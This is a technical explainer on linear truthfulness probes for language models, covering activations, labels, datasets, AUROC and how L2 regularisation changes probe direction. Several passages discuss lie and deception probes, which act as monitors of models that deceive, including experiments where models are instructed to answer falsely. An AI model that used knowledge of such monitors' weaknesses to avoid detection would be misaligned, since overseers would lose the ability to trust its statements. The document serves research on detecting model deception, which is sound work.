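# Logistic-regression probes for truthfulness: regularisation, data splits and dataset artefacts

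## What a truthfulness probe is and how it is scored

A truthfulness probe is a small classifier that takes the numbers a language model computes while processing a sentence and returns a probability that the sentence is true. The probe is separate from the language model and leaves it unchanged. Researchers fit it on sentences whose truth they know, hoping it will also work on sentences nobody has checked. They want such a tool because language models produce false statements in the same fluent, confident tone as true ones, so readers often can't tell them apart from the text alone.

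Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, argued informally that a language model's internals might distinguish true statements from false ones because different words tend to follow each, so the distinction helps the model predict the next word. After "The sun orbits the Earth", a likely continuation is that this was a misconception from the past, whereas after "The Earth orbits the sun", the text more likely moves on to other planets. To study a toy version of this argument, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer model on text in which true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. The model memorised individual facts within a few training steps and only much later came to separate true statements from false ones, at which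 point its predictions improved again. This shows at least one way the separation can arise, and their experiments with full-sized models fit the same pattern.

### From a sentence to a probability

A language model given the sentence "The city of Paris is in France." first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (the full stop is its own token), and turns each token into a long list of numbers. A series of layers then updates these lists. Each layer adds its output to what it received, and the running total is called the residual stream. Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so only the list at the final full stop can draw on the whole sentence. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the main open model tested in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026), has 32 layers, and each list holds 4,096 numbers. The list at one layer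 and one token position is called an activation.

The researcher records the model's activation at the full stop of each sentence, at a chosen layer, and labels it 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. For example, the activation for "The city of Baghdad is in China" is labelled 0. A training set contains a few hundred or a few thousand of these pairs of activation and label.

A linear probe consists of a weight vector $w$, with one weight for each number in the activation $h$, and a single extra number $b$, the bias. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds everything up, and passes the sum through the logistic function $\sigma$, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1:

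$$z = w \cdot h + b, \qquad p = \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The result $p$ is the probe's probability that the statement is true. The usual decision rule is to classify a statement as true when $p$ is at least 0.5, which happens exactly when $z$ is at least 0.

The arithmetic is easier to see with an activation of three numbers instead of 4,096. With $h = (0.5, -1, 2)$, $w = (1, 0.5, 1)$ and $b = -0.5$, the sum is $0.5 - 0.5 + 2 - 0.5 = 1.5$, and $\sigma(1.5)$ is about 0.82, so the probe classifies the statement as true. Logistic regression fits the probe by searching for the $w$ and $b$ that make such probabilities agree with the labels. If the probe gives a statement probability $p$ of being true, the loss is $-\ln p$ when the label is 1 and $-\ln(1-p)$ when it is 0. A probability of 0.82 therefore gives a loss of 0.20 if the statement is true and 1.70 if it is false. Most implementations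 add an L2 penalty, which grows with the length of the weight vector and matters a good deal when there are more weights than training statements. This is usually the case. For example, Poulis and colleagues fit 4,096 weights on 1,116 city statements and keep 478 back for testing.

Geometrically, the weight vector gives a direction in the 4,096-dimensional space of activations, and the probe scores an activation by how far it lies along that direction. This literature calls it a "truth direction", but "probe direction" is more cautious, since it is disputed whether the direction has to do with truth. Poulis and colleagues subtract the average training activation from every activation and use no bias, which is equivalent to fixing $b$ at the value that puts the average activation on the boundary. A mean-difference probe gets a direction without searching for weights, by taking the mean activation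 of the true examples minus the mean of the false ones.

### From a small network to a single direction

The best-known early classifier of this sort, by Azaria and Mitchell, was a small nonlinear neural network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. They collected 6,084 statements on six topics, trained the network on five topics and tested it on the sixth, and repeated this for each topic in turn. Average accuracy was 71% with activations from OPT-6.7b and 83% with activations from LLaMA2-7b, where guessing gives about 50%. Both averages are for the best of the five layers they tried. Accuracy also varied widely by topic, and the best layer of LLaMA2-7b gave 92% on cities but 69% on chemical elements. Prompting OPT-6.7b with a few labelled examples and asking whether statements were true gave only 54% accuracy, so the activations held information about truth that this prompting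 did not bring out.

A probe with hidden layers can do a fair amount of computing of its own, which makes it unclear how much of a high score is due to the activations. *Not One Belief* (2026) repeats the standard warning that a probe can learn the task itself instead of revealing what the model encodes. A linear probe is less able to do this because it only computes a weighted sum of the activations. Linear probing predates its use on truth. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes on image-recognition networks, and that in 2023 Li and colleagues fitted one logistic-regression probe to each attention head of a language model (an attention head is one of the parts of a layer that move information between tokens). Marks and Tegmark (2023) argued in *The Geometry of Truth* that large models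 represent the truth of simple factual statements linearly, and linear probes have been the default since. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier truth, lie and deception probes, all of them linear, and reported that the probes differ mainly in their training data.

### Choices made before fitting

Two people can both say that they fitted a logistic-regression probe for truth on the same model and mean quite different things.

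Different studies may have used different layers. Azaria and Mitchell found that the 20th of 32 layers worked best for OPT-6.7b and the 16th for LLaMA2-7b. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) chose the layer with the highest ratio of the average separation between true and false activations to the scatter within each class. For LLaMA3-8B, this was layer 12. Poulis and colleagues found that the same ratio peaked at different layers for different tasks, so they fitted a probe at every layer. City facts became almost perfectly separable from around layer 4, and one-step sums like "37 + 15 = 52" much later.

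The choice of token also matters. The final full stop is popular partly because Marks and Tegmark found that swapping activations at that position changed whether the model labelled the statement true or false. They also found that at the last word, the largest differences between activations sometimes reflect only which word it is, so statements ending in "China" cluster together whether true or false. For longer answers, a common alternative is to average the activations over all tokens. This avoids relying on a single position but may dilute the signal, because earlier work summarised in *Not One Belief* found truthfulness signals concentrated in the exact tokens of the answer (such as "Paris" in a sentence-long reply about the capital of France). Another option is to add a question and probe the reply. *Did you lie?* (2026) asks the model "Did you lie in the last message" and probes the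 yes-or-no token in its reply.

The format of the input also affects the probe. Poulis and colleagues compared the bare statement with a prompt that puts "Is the following correct?" before it and "Answer:" after it, and for simple city facts the two probe directions were almost at right angles. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports a much milder effect from chat formatting, the markers that separate a user's turn from the assistant's. A probe fitted on raw text kept its direction on chat-formatted statements, and only the offset changed, so all the scores moved up or down together. These results don't have to conflict, because an instruction to evaluate a statement gives the model a different task, while a chat template mostly changes how the statement is presented. Even a change in offset, though, may mean that a threshold of 0.5 no longer separates the true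 statements from the false ones.

Finally, the text may come from the experimenter or from the model. Azaria and Mitchell trained their classifier on statements they supplied, and also tested it on 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b wrote and three people fact-checked. It classified between 56% and 64% of these correctly, depending on the layer. The errors may be partly due to the sentences, which were less clearly true or false than the template statements. For example, all three judges marked "Lima gets an average of 1 hour of sunshine per day" as false, but it is true in winter.

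Text that a model generates is also difficult to use, because experimenters usually have to change the prompt to get both true and false answers, and a probe can then predict the label from the prompt alone. Von Klinski and colleagues had this problem with answers that models gave as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. To avoid it, they pasted the truthful and false answers into the assistant's turn under the same persona prompt, although the model would not normally have written the truthful one there. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) take the activation at the last token of the prompt, so the model's answer cannot influence it.

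### What the label records

A 1 in the label column may mean that the statement is true in the world, that it agrees with what the model would say by default, or that the model is not lying. These definitions can give the same statement different labels.

Marks and Tegmark label a statement by whether it is true of the world, so "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" is false. A question followed by a correct answer has no truth value in their sense. They also do not count it as deception when a model told to answer incorrectly says that Paris is in Egypt, because the model is following an instruction. The label does not depend on the model's attitude to the statement. If an experimenter types "The city of Baghdad is in China" and the model merely processes it, the statement is still labelled false, although nobody has lied.

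A model can also generate a false sentence without lying. Azaria and Mitchell give the example of a generated sentence that places the Moroccan town of Tiztoutine in Niger. They suggest that this happened because the model had already generated the words "the republic of", which rule out Morocco, a kingdom. The sentence's truth label is 0, but calling it a lie would require evidence that the model encodes the right answer internally and gave a different one.

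That evidence requires a working definition of what the model believes. Von Klinski and colleagues define "default belief" as what the ordinary assistant says consistently when it has no incentive to lie. They sample five answers to each question under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" and discard the questions on which the assistant disagrees with the facts. A lie is then an answer that contradicts the default belief, even when it suits the persona the model is playing, so a model playing a Ptolemaic astronomer lies when it denies that the Earth goes round the Sun. They defend this choice on grounds of safety, since the user is exposed to the same false content either way, though one could reasonably object that an actor isn't a liar. Because they discard the questions the assistant gets wrong, default belief and truth coincide on their data, and a probe that does well there could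 be tracking either. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which is designed to measure honesty separately from accuracy, similarly identifies beliefs by looking for answers that stay consistent across several related questions.

Some datasets use a label that is easier to collect, which is whether the prompt told the model to deceive. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) calculates how often this label agrees with "the model lied" in a game with honest and deceptive instructions. When the two instructions are equally common, the rate is $\frac{1}{2}[(1-d_{\mathrm{honest}})+d_{\mathrm{deceptive}}]$, where $d$ is the share of trials on which the model lies under that instruction. If a model lies 10% of the time when told to be honest and 70% of the time when told to deceive (made-up numbers), the two labels agree on 80% of trials. A probe that detected lying perfectly would then score 80% against the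 instruction label, while one that detected only the instruction would score 100%.

### Where the statements come from

Most probing work uses templated statements. The most commonly used set is Marks and Tegmark's cities data, which uses the template "The city of [city] is in [country]." They took cities of more than 500,000 people from a public list, left out city-states and ambiguous names, and wrote one true and one false statement for each city. For each false statement, they drew the wrong country at random, in proportion to how often each country occurs in the true statements. Without this weighting, most statements ending in "China" would be true, because China has so many large cities, and a probe could do well from the last word alone. A second set pairs Spanish words with right or wrong English translations. Marks and Tegmark also made negated versions of both sets by inserting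 "not".

Bürger and colleagues combine these with material from Azaria and Mitchell to get six topics, and the sizes are modest:

| Topic | Statements | Example | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 1,496 | The city of Bhopal is in India. | yes |
| Spanish–English translations | 354 | The Spanish word 'uno' means 'one'. | yes |
| Element symbols | 186 | Indium has the symbol As. | no |
| Animal classes | 164 | The giant anteater is a fish. | no |
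| Inventors' home countries | 406 | Galileo Galilei lived in Italy. | yes |
| Scientific facts | 561 | The moon orbits around the Earth. | yes |

All but the last follow a fixed template. This keeps the data controlled, since true and false statements differ in one word and their labels are rarely in doubt. But the statements are so uncontroversial that, as Marks and Tegmark concede, researchers cannot use them to distinguish "true" from "widely believed".

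Question-answer benchmarks are another source of labelled data. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) has 817 questions in 38 categories, written to be ones that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. Each question comes with true and false reference answers, so a researcher can pair the question with each answer, run the text through a model, and collect labelled activations. The standard is literal truth about the real world, but an answer counts as truthful if it avoids saying anything false, so "No comment" counts. The labels are less certain than those for cities. An outside checker who had to pick the true answer from a pair disagreed with Lin and colleagues on 7% of a sample of 100 questions, though they suspect that some of those were the checker's mistakes. They intended the benchmark as a test for models that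 had seen none of it, and its use as training data for probes has revealed surface cues in the wording of the answers.

### Accuracy and AUROC

Accuracy is the share of statements that the probe labels correctly at a given threshold. It is easy to understand, but it depends on the threshold and the mix of labels as well as the quality of the probe. If 90% of the statements are true, a probe that always answers "true" has 90% accuracy. Most of the datasets above are balanced, so chance accuracy on them is 50%.

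AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not require a threshold. It is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. A value of 1 means that every true statement outranks every false one, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means that every false statement outranks every true one. When Poulis and colleagues took probes fitted on plain city statements at layers 4 to 10 and applied them to the negated versions, AUROC was close to 0, meaning that the probes still separated true statements from false ones but almost always ranked the false ones higher.

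A probe can have a perfect AUROC without perfect accuracy. Suppose it gives three true statements the probabilities 0.98, 0.95 and 0.91, and three false ones 0.84, 0.72 and 0.30. With a threshold of 0.5, it classifies five of the six as true and gets four right, an accuracy of 67%. But the true statement scores higher in all nine pairings of a true statement with a false one, so AUROC is 1. Raising the threshold to 0.88 increases accuracy to 100% without changing the probe direction. If the first false statement had scored 0.93 instead of 0.84, it would outrank one true statement, and AUROC would drop to 8/9, or 0.89.

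This happened to Azaria and Mitchell with sentences that OPT-6.7b had written. Their classifier on the 28th layer had an accuracy of 63.6% and an AUROC of 0.76, and the classifiers labelled roughly 70% of the sentences true when just under half were. They then used 30% of the sentences to pick a better threshold, about 0.88 on average, and accuracy on the remaining 70% was 71.3%. Low accuracy on new data can therefore mean that the ranking has failed or only that the threshold is in the wrong place, and accuracy alone isn't enough to tell which.

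AUROC is not enough on its own to judge a probe, because anyone who wants to use the probe has to choose a threshold. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found for medical questions that a threshold tuned on one style of writing did not carry over to another, even where AUROC did. A probe with a high AUROC can also perform weakly at the strict thresholds that matter in practice. In *Social Priors* (2026), a single direction, fitted once on Qwen3-32B and then applied inside 15 models, had a median AUROC of 0.96 on 200 held-out statements. At a threshold that allowed 1% false positives, it caught a median of 50% of positives, though this figure is rough because 1% of so few statements is only one or two. *Did you lie?* uses a strict threshold from the start, set so that the probe flags 1% of ordinary text.

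### What a held-out score establishes

If a probe fitted on most of the city statements ranks or labels the rest almost perfectly, with a sensible threshold and clean labels, then something in the activations correlates with the labels even on statements the probe was not fitted on. That something could be truth, but it could also be likelihood. Marks and Tegmark report that truth correlates with the log-probability LLaMA-2-70B assigns to a statement at 0.85 for cities and 0.95 for translations, so a probe that tracked only how expected a sentence is would do well on both. In other datasets, the probe could be tracking wording, although *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) found one case, transfer from number comparisons to Spanish translations, where a classifier that used only the words stayed at 0.49 while published probes reached 0.97.

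Testing a probe on held-out statements from the same template cannot show whether it detects truth or likelihood, because the two are correlated in the test set just as they are in the training set. A high score supports the claim that these activations predict these labels. How far it supports the stronger claim that the probe detects truth depends on which other explanations the data can rule out.

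## What L2 regularisation does to the probe

Truthfulness probes usually have more weights than training statements, as the city probe of Poulis and colleagues does. A linear probe with this many weights can fit any set of training labels perfectly, and infinitely many weight vectors do so. These vectors can point in quite different directions and classify new statements differently. The L2 penalty largely determines which one the researcher gets.

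### More weights than statements

A probe on $d$-dimensional activations can fit any labelling of up to $d + 1$ statements, provided the activations are in general position (no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on). Requiring $z = 1$ for every statement labelled 1 and $z = -1$ for every statement labelled 0 gives one linear equation per statement, $w \cdot h + b = \pm 1$. The unknowns are the $d$ weights and the bias, so up to $d + 1$ of these equations have a solution whatever the labels. With 4,096-dimensional activations, the probe can therefore fit even random labels on up to 4,097 statements.

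Thomas Cover's 1965 paper on linear inequalities in pattern recognition gives the share of labellings that remain separable when there are more statements than that:

$$\text{share separable} = 2^{1-n}\sum_{k=0}^{d}\binom{n-1}{k}$$

The share of separable labellings is 1 for $n \le d+1$ and one half at $n = 2(d+1)$. In high dimensions, nearly all of the drop happens close to this second value of $n$. With $d = 4096$, the share is still above 99% at 7,900 statements. The six topics that Bürger and colleagues combined contain 3,167 statements, few enough that every labelling is separable. Azaria and Mitchell's 6,084 statements would almost certainly be separable with coin-flip labels. A training accuracy of 100% is therefore no evidence that the activations contain information about truth.

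Held-out accuracy doesn't have this problem, because a probe fitted to coin flips gets about 50% on new coin flips. But Cover's result guarantees that a separating weight vector exists without limiting how large the weights have to be, and large weights matter for held-out data too. If two activations differ by only 0.01, in a single coordinate, and have opposite labels, the probe needs a weight of 200 on that coordinate to give one of them $z = 1$ and the other $z = -1$. Small differences in that coordinate will then change $z$ a lot on new activations.

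If a probe's weights and bias put every training statement on the correct side, doubling them lowers the loss on every statement. In the three-number example earlier, a true statement had $z = 1.5$, a probability of 0.82 and a loss of 0.20. Doubling the weights and bias gives $z = 3$, a probability of 0.95 and a loss of 0.05. Without a penalty, therefore, no finite weights are best, and the weights grow until the software stops. Doubling does not change accuracy or AUROC, but it makes the probe more confident in its mistakes. A false statement at $z = 1.5$ has a loss of 1.70, which doubling raises to 3.05.

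### Random labels as a test of the probe

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a measurement that addresses the worry about coin-flip labels. They studied probes for grammar, such as one that predicts from a word's activation whether the word is a noun, a verb or another part of speech. They compared each real task with a control task, in which each word gets a random tag and keeps it wherever the word occurs. These tags have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can predict them in new sentences only if it has memorised each word's tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a probe scored 95% on the real task and 85% on the control, its selectivity would be 10 points, and some of the 95% might come from the probe's own memorisation rather than from the language model.

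Hewitt and Liang found that the popular probes of the time were not selective on ELMo, an early language model. They also found that dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, did not make multi-layer probes more selective, but other forms of regularisation did. A researcher therefore can't assume that every form of regularisation will make a probe more selective.

Their method needs some adapting for truth. If each statement gets its own random label, no probe can predict the labels of held-out statements, so all probes look perfectly selective. The random labels have to be assigned to something that recurs across statements, which in the cities data could be the country. One could randomly assign each country a 0 or 1, label each statement by the country it ends in, and test how well the probe predicts these labels for new cities. An L2 penalty should increase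 selectivity if truth shifts the activations by a large and consistent amount, because the probe can then detect truth with small weights but probably needs larger ones for an arbitrary grouping of countries. High selectivity doesn't rule out artefacts, since a surface cue can be just as easy to learn as truth.

### The penalised objective and its two limits

With an L2 penalty, the probe minimises

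$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

where $\ell_i$ is the logistic loss on statement $i$, $\lVert w\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared weights, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. The bias $b$ is usually exempt. For any $\lambda$ above zero there is exactly one best $w$, because beyond some length the penalty grows faster than the loss falls.

At the minimum the derivative with respect to $w$ is zero, which gives

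$$w=\frac{1}{\lambda n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-p_i)\,h_i$$

where $y_i$ is the label and $p_i$ the probe's probability. The weight vector is thus a sum of the training activations, each multiplied by the probe's error on that statement. True statements enter with a positive sign, false ones with a negative sign, and statements on which the probe is already confident and correct contribute very little. The two limits of $\lambda$ both follow from this formula.

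Take a very large $\lambda$ first. The weights are then close to zero, and with equal numbers of true and false statements every probability is close to 0.5. The error is about $+\frac12$ for each of the $n/2$ true statements and $-\frac12$ for each of the $n/2$ false ones. Writing $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ for the mean activations of the true and false statements,

$$w\approx\frac{1}{\lambda n}\left(\frac{n}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{2}\,\mu_+-\frac{n}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{2}\,\mu_-\right)=\frac{\mu_+-\mu_-}{4\lambda}$$

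So a heavily penalised logistic-regression probe has the same direction as a mean-difference probe. Its weights are tiny, but this doesn't affect AUROC, which depends only on how the probe ranks the statements. If a share $\pi$ of the statements is true, the factor $\frac14$ becomes $\pi(1-\pi)$ and the direction stays the same. But accuracy can suffer when the classes are unbalanced. If 70% of the statements are true, for example, all the predicted probabilities end up near 0.7, and a threshold of 0.5 labels every statement true.

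As $\lambda$ approaches zero on separable data, the weights grow and the errors shrink at very different rates. For a correctly classified statement far from the boundary, the error is roughly $e^{-|z|}$. If one statement has $|z| = 5$ and another has $|z| = 10$, the first has about 150 times the error of the second. Doubling the weights increases this ratio to about 22,000. Eventually only the statements closest to the boundary contribute noticeably to the sum.

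The resulting direction has the largest margin, which is the distance between the boundary and the nearest training statement. If $w$ has a large fixed length $r$ and its direction has margin $m$, the average loss is between about $e^{-rm}/n$ and about $e^{-rm}$. Once $r is large enough, a direction with a larger $m$ has the lower loss, because the exponential gap between the two directions outgrows the factor of $n$. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that plain gradient descent with no penalty tends to the same direction, and Marks and Tegmark rely on their result. Convergence is extremely slow because the remaining error in the direction shrinks only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so in practice an unpenalised probe depends on when the solver stopped.

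As $\lambda$ decreases, the probe's direction shifts from depending on all the statements equally to depending on a few hard cases. A single mislabelled statement near the boundary can therefore distort the direction a lot when $\lambda$ is very small, but very little when it is very large.

### Why the best classifier is not the mean difference

The mean difference can be a poor choice of direction. Marks and Tegmark describe a case in which truth shifts the activations along one direction and an unrelated feature shifts them along another that is not at right angles to the first. The unrelated feature is equally common among true and false statements, so it carries no information about the label, but it changes which direction classifies best.

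For example, suppose an activation has two coordinates. It moves 1 to the right if the statement is true and 1 to the left if it is false. The other feature, perhaps the sentence's formality, adds $-3$, 0 or 3 to both coordinates. The three true statements are then at $(-2,-3)$, $(1,0)$ and $(4,3)$, and the three false ones at $(-4,-3)$, $(-1,0)$ and $(2,3)$.

The mean difference is $(2,0)$, the direction in which truth moves the activations. But a probe with this direction uses only the first coordinate, and formality moves that coordinate more than truth does. The probe labels the true statement $(-2,-3)$ false and the false statement $(2,3)$ true, so it classifies four of the six statements correctly. Subtracting the second coordinate from the first gives 1 for every true statement and $-1$ for every false one. The second coordinate can't separate the classes alone, since both have the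 same values on it, but it measures formality, so subtracting it removes formality's effect on the first. The best classifying direction is therefore $(1,-1)$, at 45 degrees to the mean difference.

Fitting penalised logistic regression to these six points gives the following:

| $\lambda$ | Angle to the mean difference | Accuracy on the six points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7° | 67% |
| 1 | 31° | 67% |
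| 0.1 | 42° | 100% |
| 0.01 | 44° | 100% |

The probe's direction rotates steadily as $\lambda$ changes, but its accuracy changes only once, when $\lambda$ passes 0.72. Accuracy can therefore fail to reflect most of the penalty's effect on the direction.

A simple approximation describes the rotation. As long as the probabilities stay fairly close to 0.5,

$$w\approx(\Sigma+4\lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_+-\mu_-)$$

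where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together, and $I$ is the identity matrix. In the example this is within one degree of the exact answer for the first three rows. It also explains where the penalty has its effect. Suppose the activations vary along some principal direction with variance $v$. Compared with no penalty, the weight on that direction shrinks by a factor of $v/(v+4\lambda)$. At $\lambda = 0.0013$, a direction with variance 1 keeps more than 99% of its weight, while one with variance 0.0005 keeps less than a tenth. The penalty mostly suppresses directions in which the training activations hardly vary, and these are also the ones a probe would need for memorising arbitrary labels.

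With $\lambda = 0$, the approximation becomes $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+-\mu_-)$, the direction used in linear discriminant analysis. Marks and Tegmark apply a version of the $\Sigma^{-1}$ correction to their mean-difference probes when the test statements come from the same dataset as the training statements, but not when they come from other datasets. They also show that the corrected direction is the same as the logistic-regression direction if the true and false activations follow Gaussian distributions with the same covariance and training data are unlimited.

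Unlimited data is a strong assumption, because the covariance matrix of a 4,096-dimensional activation has about 8.4 million distinct entries, too many to estimate well from a few hundred statements. In *HalluTracer*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this kind of estimation in a much easier setting. They fitted one linear probe per layer and combined the few dozen scores by either averaging them or weighting them with the inverse covariance. Over 18 combinations of model and dataset, the two methods never differed by more than 0.72 points of AUROC (on a scale of 100), and the plain average was ahead by 0.08 points overall. When they estimated the weights from a sixteenth of the training data, the weighted score was 0.2 to 9.2 points below the plain average in all 18 cases.

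Shrinkage, which pulls the estimated covariance towards a simpler one, brought the weighted score back to within 0.58 points of the average. This is a best case, because Guo and colleagues chose the amount of shrinkage by its held-out performance. In their smallest training sets, there were 3 to 28 covariance entries to estimate for each example in the rarer class. For 4,096-dimensional activations and 790 balanced statements, the figure is about 21,000. Logistic regression has the same shortage of information, even though it never computes the covariance matrix. Adding $4\lambda I$ to $\Sigma$ is a form of shrinkage, so the L2 penalty is a reasonable remedy.

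In the example, the mean difference is the truth direction, even though it classifies worse, because truth moves the activations along it. Marks and Tegmark give this as a reason to prefer mean-difference probes, and also report that these directions usually have more effect on the model's answers. But the argument depends on the other feature being unrelated to truth in the data. Suppose true statements are also more formal, by 1 on average. The mean difference becomes $(3,1)$, which is 18 degrees away from the truth direction, while the weakly penalised logistic probe still points along $(1,-1)$ and still cancels formality out. With real data, nobody knows in advance whether the other feature is related to truth.

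### What a value of C means

Most probing code does not use $\lambda$ directly. The Python library scikit-learn has a parameter called $C$, and its logistic regression minimises

$$\frac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2+C\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i$$

Dividing by $Cn$, which doesn't change the weights that minimise the objective, turns this into the earlier objective with $\lambda = 1/(Cn)$. The penalty therefore gets weaker as $C$ or the number of training statements $n$ increases. With the default of $C = 1$, $\lambda$ is about 0.0013 for 790 statements and about 0.00013 for 7,900.

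It makes sense for the library to penalise less when there are more data, but this can confuse comparisons. Fitting probes on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 statements with $C = 1$ throughout also weakens the penalty by a factor of 100 between the first and the last. If the direction changes, the cause could be the extra data or the weaker penalty. A smaller version of this happens in three-fold cross-validation, where software chooses $C$ by fitting on two thirds of the training data and then usually refits on all of it, which leaves the final probe with two thirds of the selected $\lambda$.

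The scale of the activations matters even more. If every activation is ten times as large, the probe can produce the same scores with weights a tenth of the size, which makes the penalty a hundredth as large. In general, multiplying the activations by $s$ has the same effect as dividing $\lambda$ by $s^2$. Activations tend to get larger in later layers, because each layer adds its output to the running total, so a fixed $C$ penalises probes on late layers less than probes on early ones. Differences in scale also affect comparisons between models.

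The usual remedy is to standardise each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed on the training data. Guo and colleagues do this before fitting and then convert the probe back to the original coordinates. A fitted weight $\tilde w_j$ on standardised coordinate $j$ becomes $\tilde w_j/\sigma_j$ on the original coordinate, where $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation, and the bias changes to compensate for the means. Comparing a probe direction with anything else inside the model requires this conversion, because the model works with the original activations.

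Standardisation also changes the direction that a strong penalty produces. The probe now points along the mean difference in standardised coordinates, so after conversion back to the original coordinates, its weight on coordinate $j$ is proportional to the mean difference divided by $\sigma_j^2$. Suppose one coordinate has a mean difference of 2 and a standard deviation of 10, and another has a mean difference of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. A plain mean-difference probe weights them 2 to 1, while the heavily penalised probe on standardised data weights them 0.02 to 1. Two papers can therefore report strongly regularised probes with very different directions if only one of them standardised. Standardising doesn't correct for correlation between coordinates, so the heavily penalised probe in the earlier two-coordinate example would still point along $(1,0)$.

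Training a probe by gradient descent may regularise it even without an explicit penalty. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights by a fixed percentage at every step, is equivalent to an L2 penalty in plain gradient descent, though not in Adam. Stopping early has a similar effect. If training starts from zero weights with balanced classes, every probability is 0.5 at first, and the first step goes exactly along $\mu_+-\mu_-$. Later steps gradually turn the direction towards the maximum margin. The number of steps therefore plays much the same role as $1/\lambda$, and a probe trained for 20 steps with no penalty may be closer to a mean-difference probe than to an unregularised one.

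Recent papers use a wide range of regularisation strengths. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) report that the code released by Long and colleagues fits a logistic-regression truth probe with no penalty. Guo and colleagues use $C = 1$ on standardised activations. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) chooses $C$ from 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 by three-fold cross-validation on the training data. With 1,200 training examples, this range corresponds to a $\lambda$ between 0.083 and 0.00008. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) standardise the activations and find that $\lambda = 1$ works best for deception probes.

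That last figure can't be interpreted on its own. Natarajan and colleagues train on about 200 facts, each under an honest and a dishonest prompt, which gives about 400 examples. If their $\lambda$ multiplies the penalty next to an average loss, as in the objective above, it corresponds to $C = 0.0025$, a strong penalty. If the loss is summed instead, it corresponds to scikit-learn's default of $C = 1$. Reproducing a probe requires the form of the objective, the number of training examples and the scaling of the activations, as well as the value of the parameter.

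### Steady accuracy and a moving direction

These differences often matter less for accuracy, because the penalty often has little effect on it. Kumar fitted probes on Gemma 3 models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, using answers to factual questions that the models were instructed to answer either honestly or falsely. On held-out examples, AUROC was at least 0.998 for all four models. He concludes that the signal is robust to the choice of regularisation.

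His evidence for this is indirect, as he doesn't report the AUROC at each value of $C$. He points out that performance is similar across many layers, that a small neural network does about as well as the linear probe, and that the confidence intervals are narrow. He also compares the penalised probe with unpenalised probes that use only the $k$ principal components of the activations, the directions along which the activations vary most. AUROC was between 0.984 and 0.998 with $k = 20$, and between 0.994 and 0.999 with $k = 50$. This comparison is the most relevant, but keeping 20 components out of thousands is itself a drastic form of regularisation. It shows that two ways of regularising give similar results, but not how well an unpenalised probe with thousands of weights would have done.

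An effect of $C$ is also hard to see when scores are near perfect. If true and false (or honest and deceptive) activations are far apart, many directions separate them, and changing the penalty only moves the probe among those directions. Harder data give a better test, and Guo and colleagues ran one, though they varied the number of weights instead of $C$. Their standard probe reads the output of a single attention head, which in Llama-2-7B has 128 numbers. They replaced this with the full residual-stream activation, which has 4,096, and otherwise kept the method the same. Llama-2-7B's AUROC rose from 0.821 to 0.822 on one benchmark and from 0.877 to 0.896 on another. Across five models and three benchmarks, the largest fall was 0.003. At least with a penalty and an average over all layers, using many times more weights barely harmed held-out performance.

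The direction is much less stable. Tiwari and colleagues examined this in an appendix, for truth probes on one layer of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. To find which concepts a probe relies on, they used a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that rewrites an activation as a sum of learned directions, called features, only a few of which are active at a time. Theirs has 16,384 features. They fitted logistic regression with $C$ at 0.01, 0.1 and 1 and with no penalty, and listed the 30 features with the largest weights in each probe. Training accuracy was between 0.980 and 1.000 at every setting.

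The Jaccard index is the number of features two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. Between the top 30 features of the unpenalised probe and those of each penalised probe, it was 0.62 at $C = 1$ (23 shared features), 0.43 at $C = 0.1$ (18) and 0.07 at $C = 0.01$ (4). The unpenalised probe and the probe with $C = 0.01$ therefore had mostly different top features, although both were at least 98% accurate.

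The accuracies were measured on the training data, where high values are expected with so many dimensions, and they come from one layer of one model. If many features have similar weights, a small rotation of the probe direction can reshuffle the top 30, so the angles between the probe directions would also have been useful. The unpenalised probe is an odd baseline, because on separable data it depends on when the solver stops. On the other hand, two random lists of 30 from 16,384 features would share about 0.05 features on average, so even the most heavily penalised probe has something in common with the unpenalised one. Even with these caveats, the result is evidence against the idea that a probe relies on one definite set of features.

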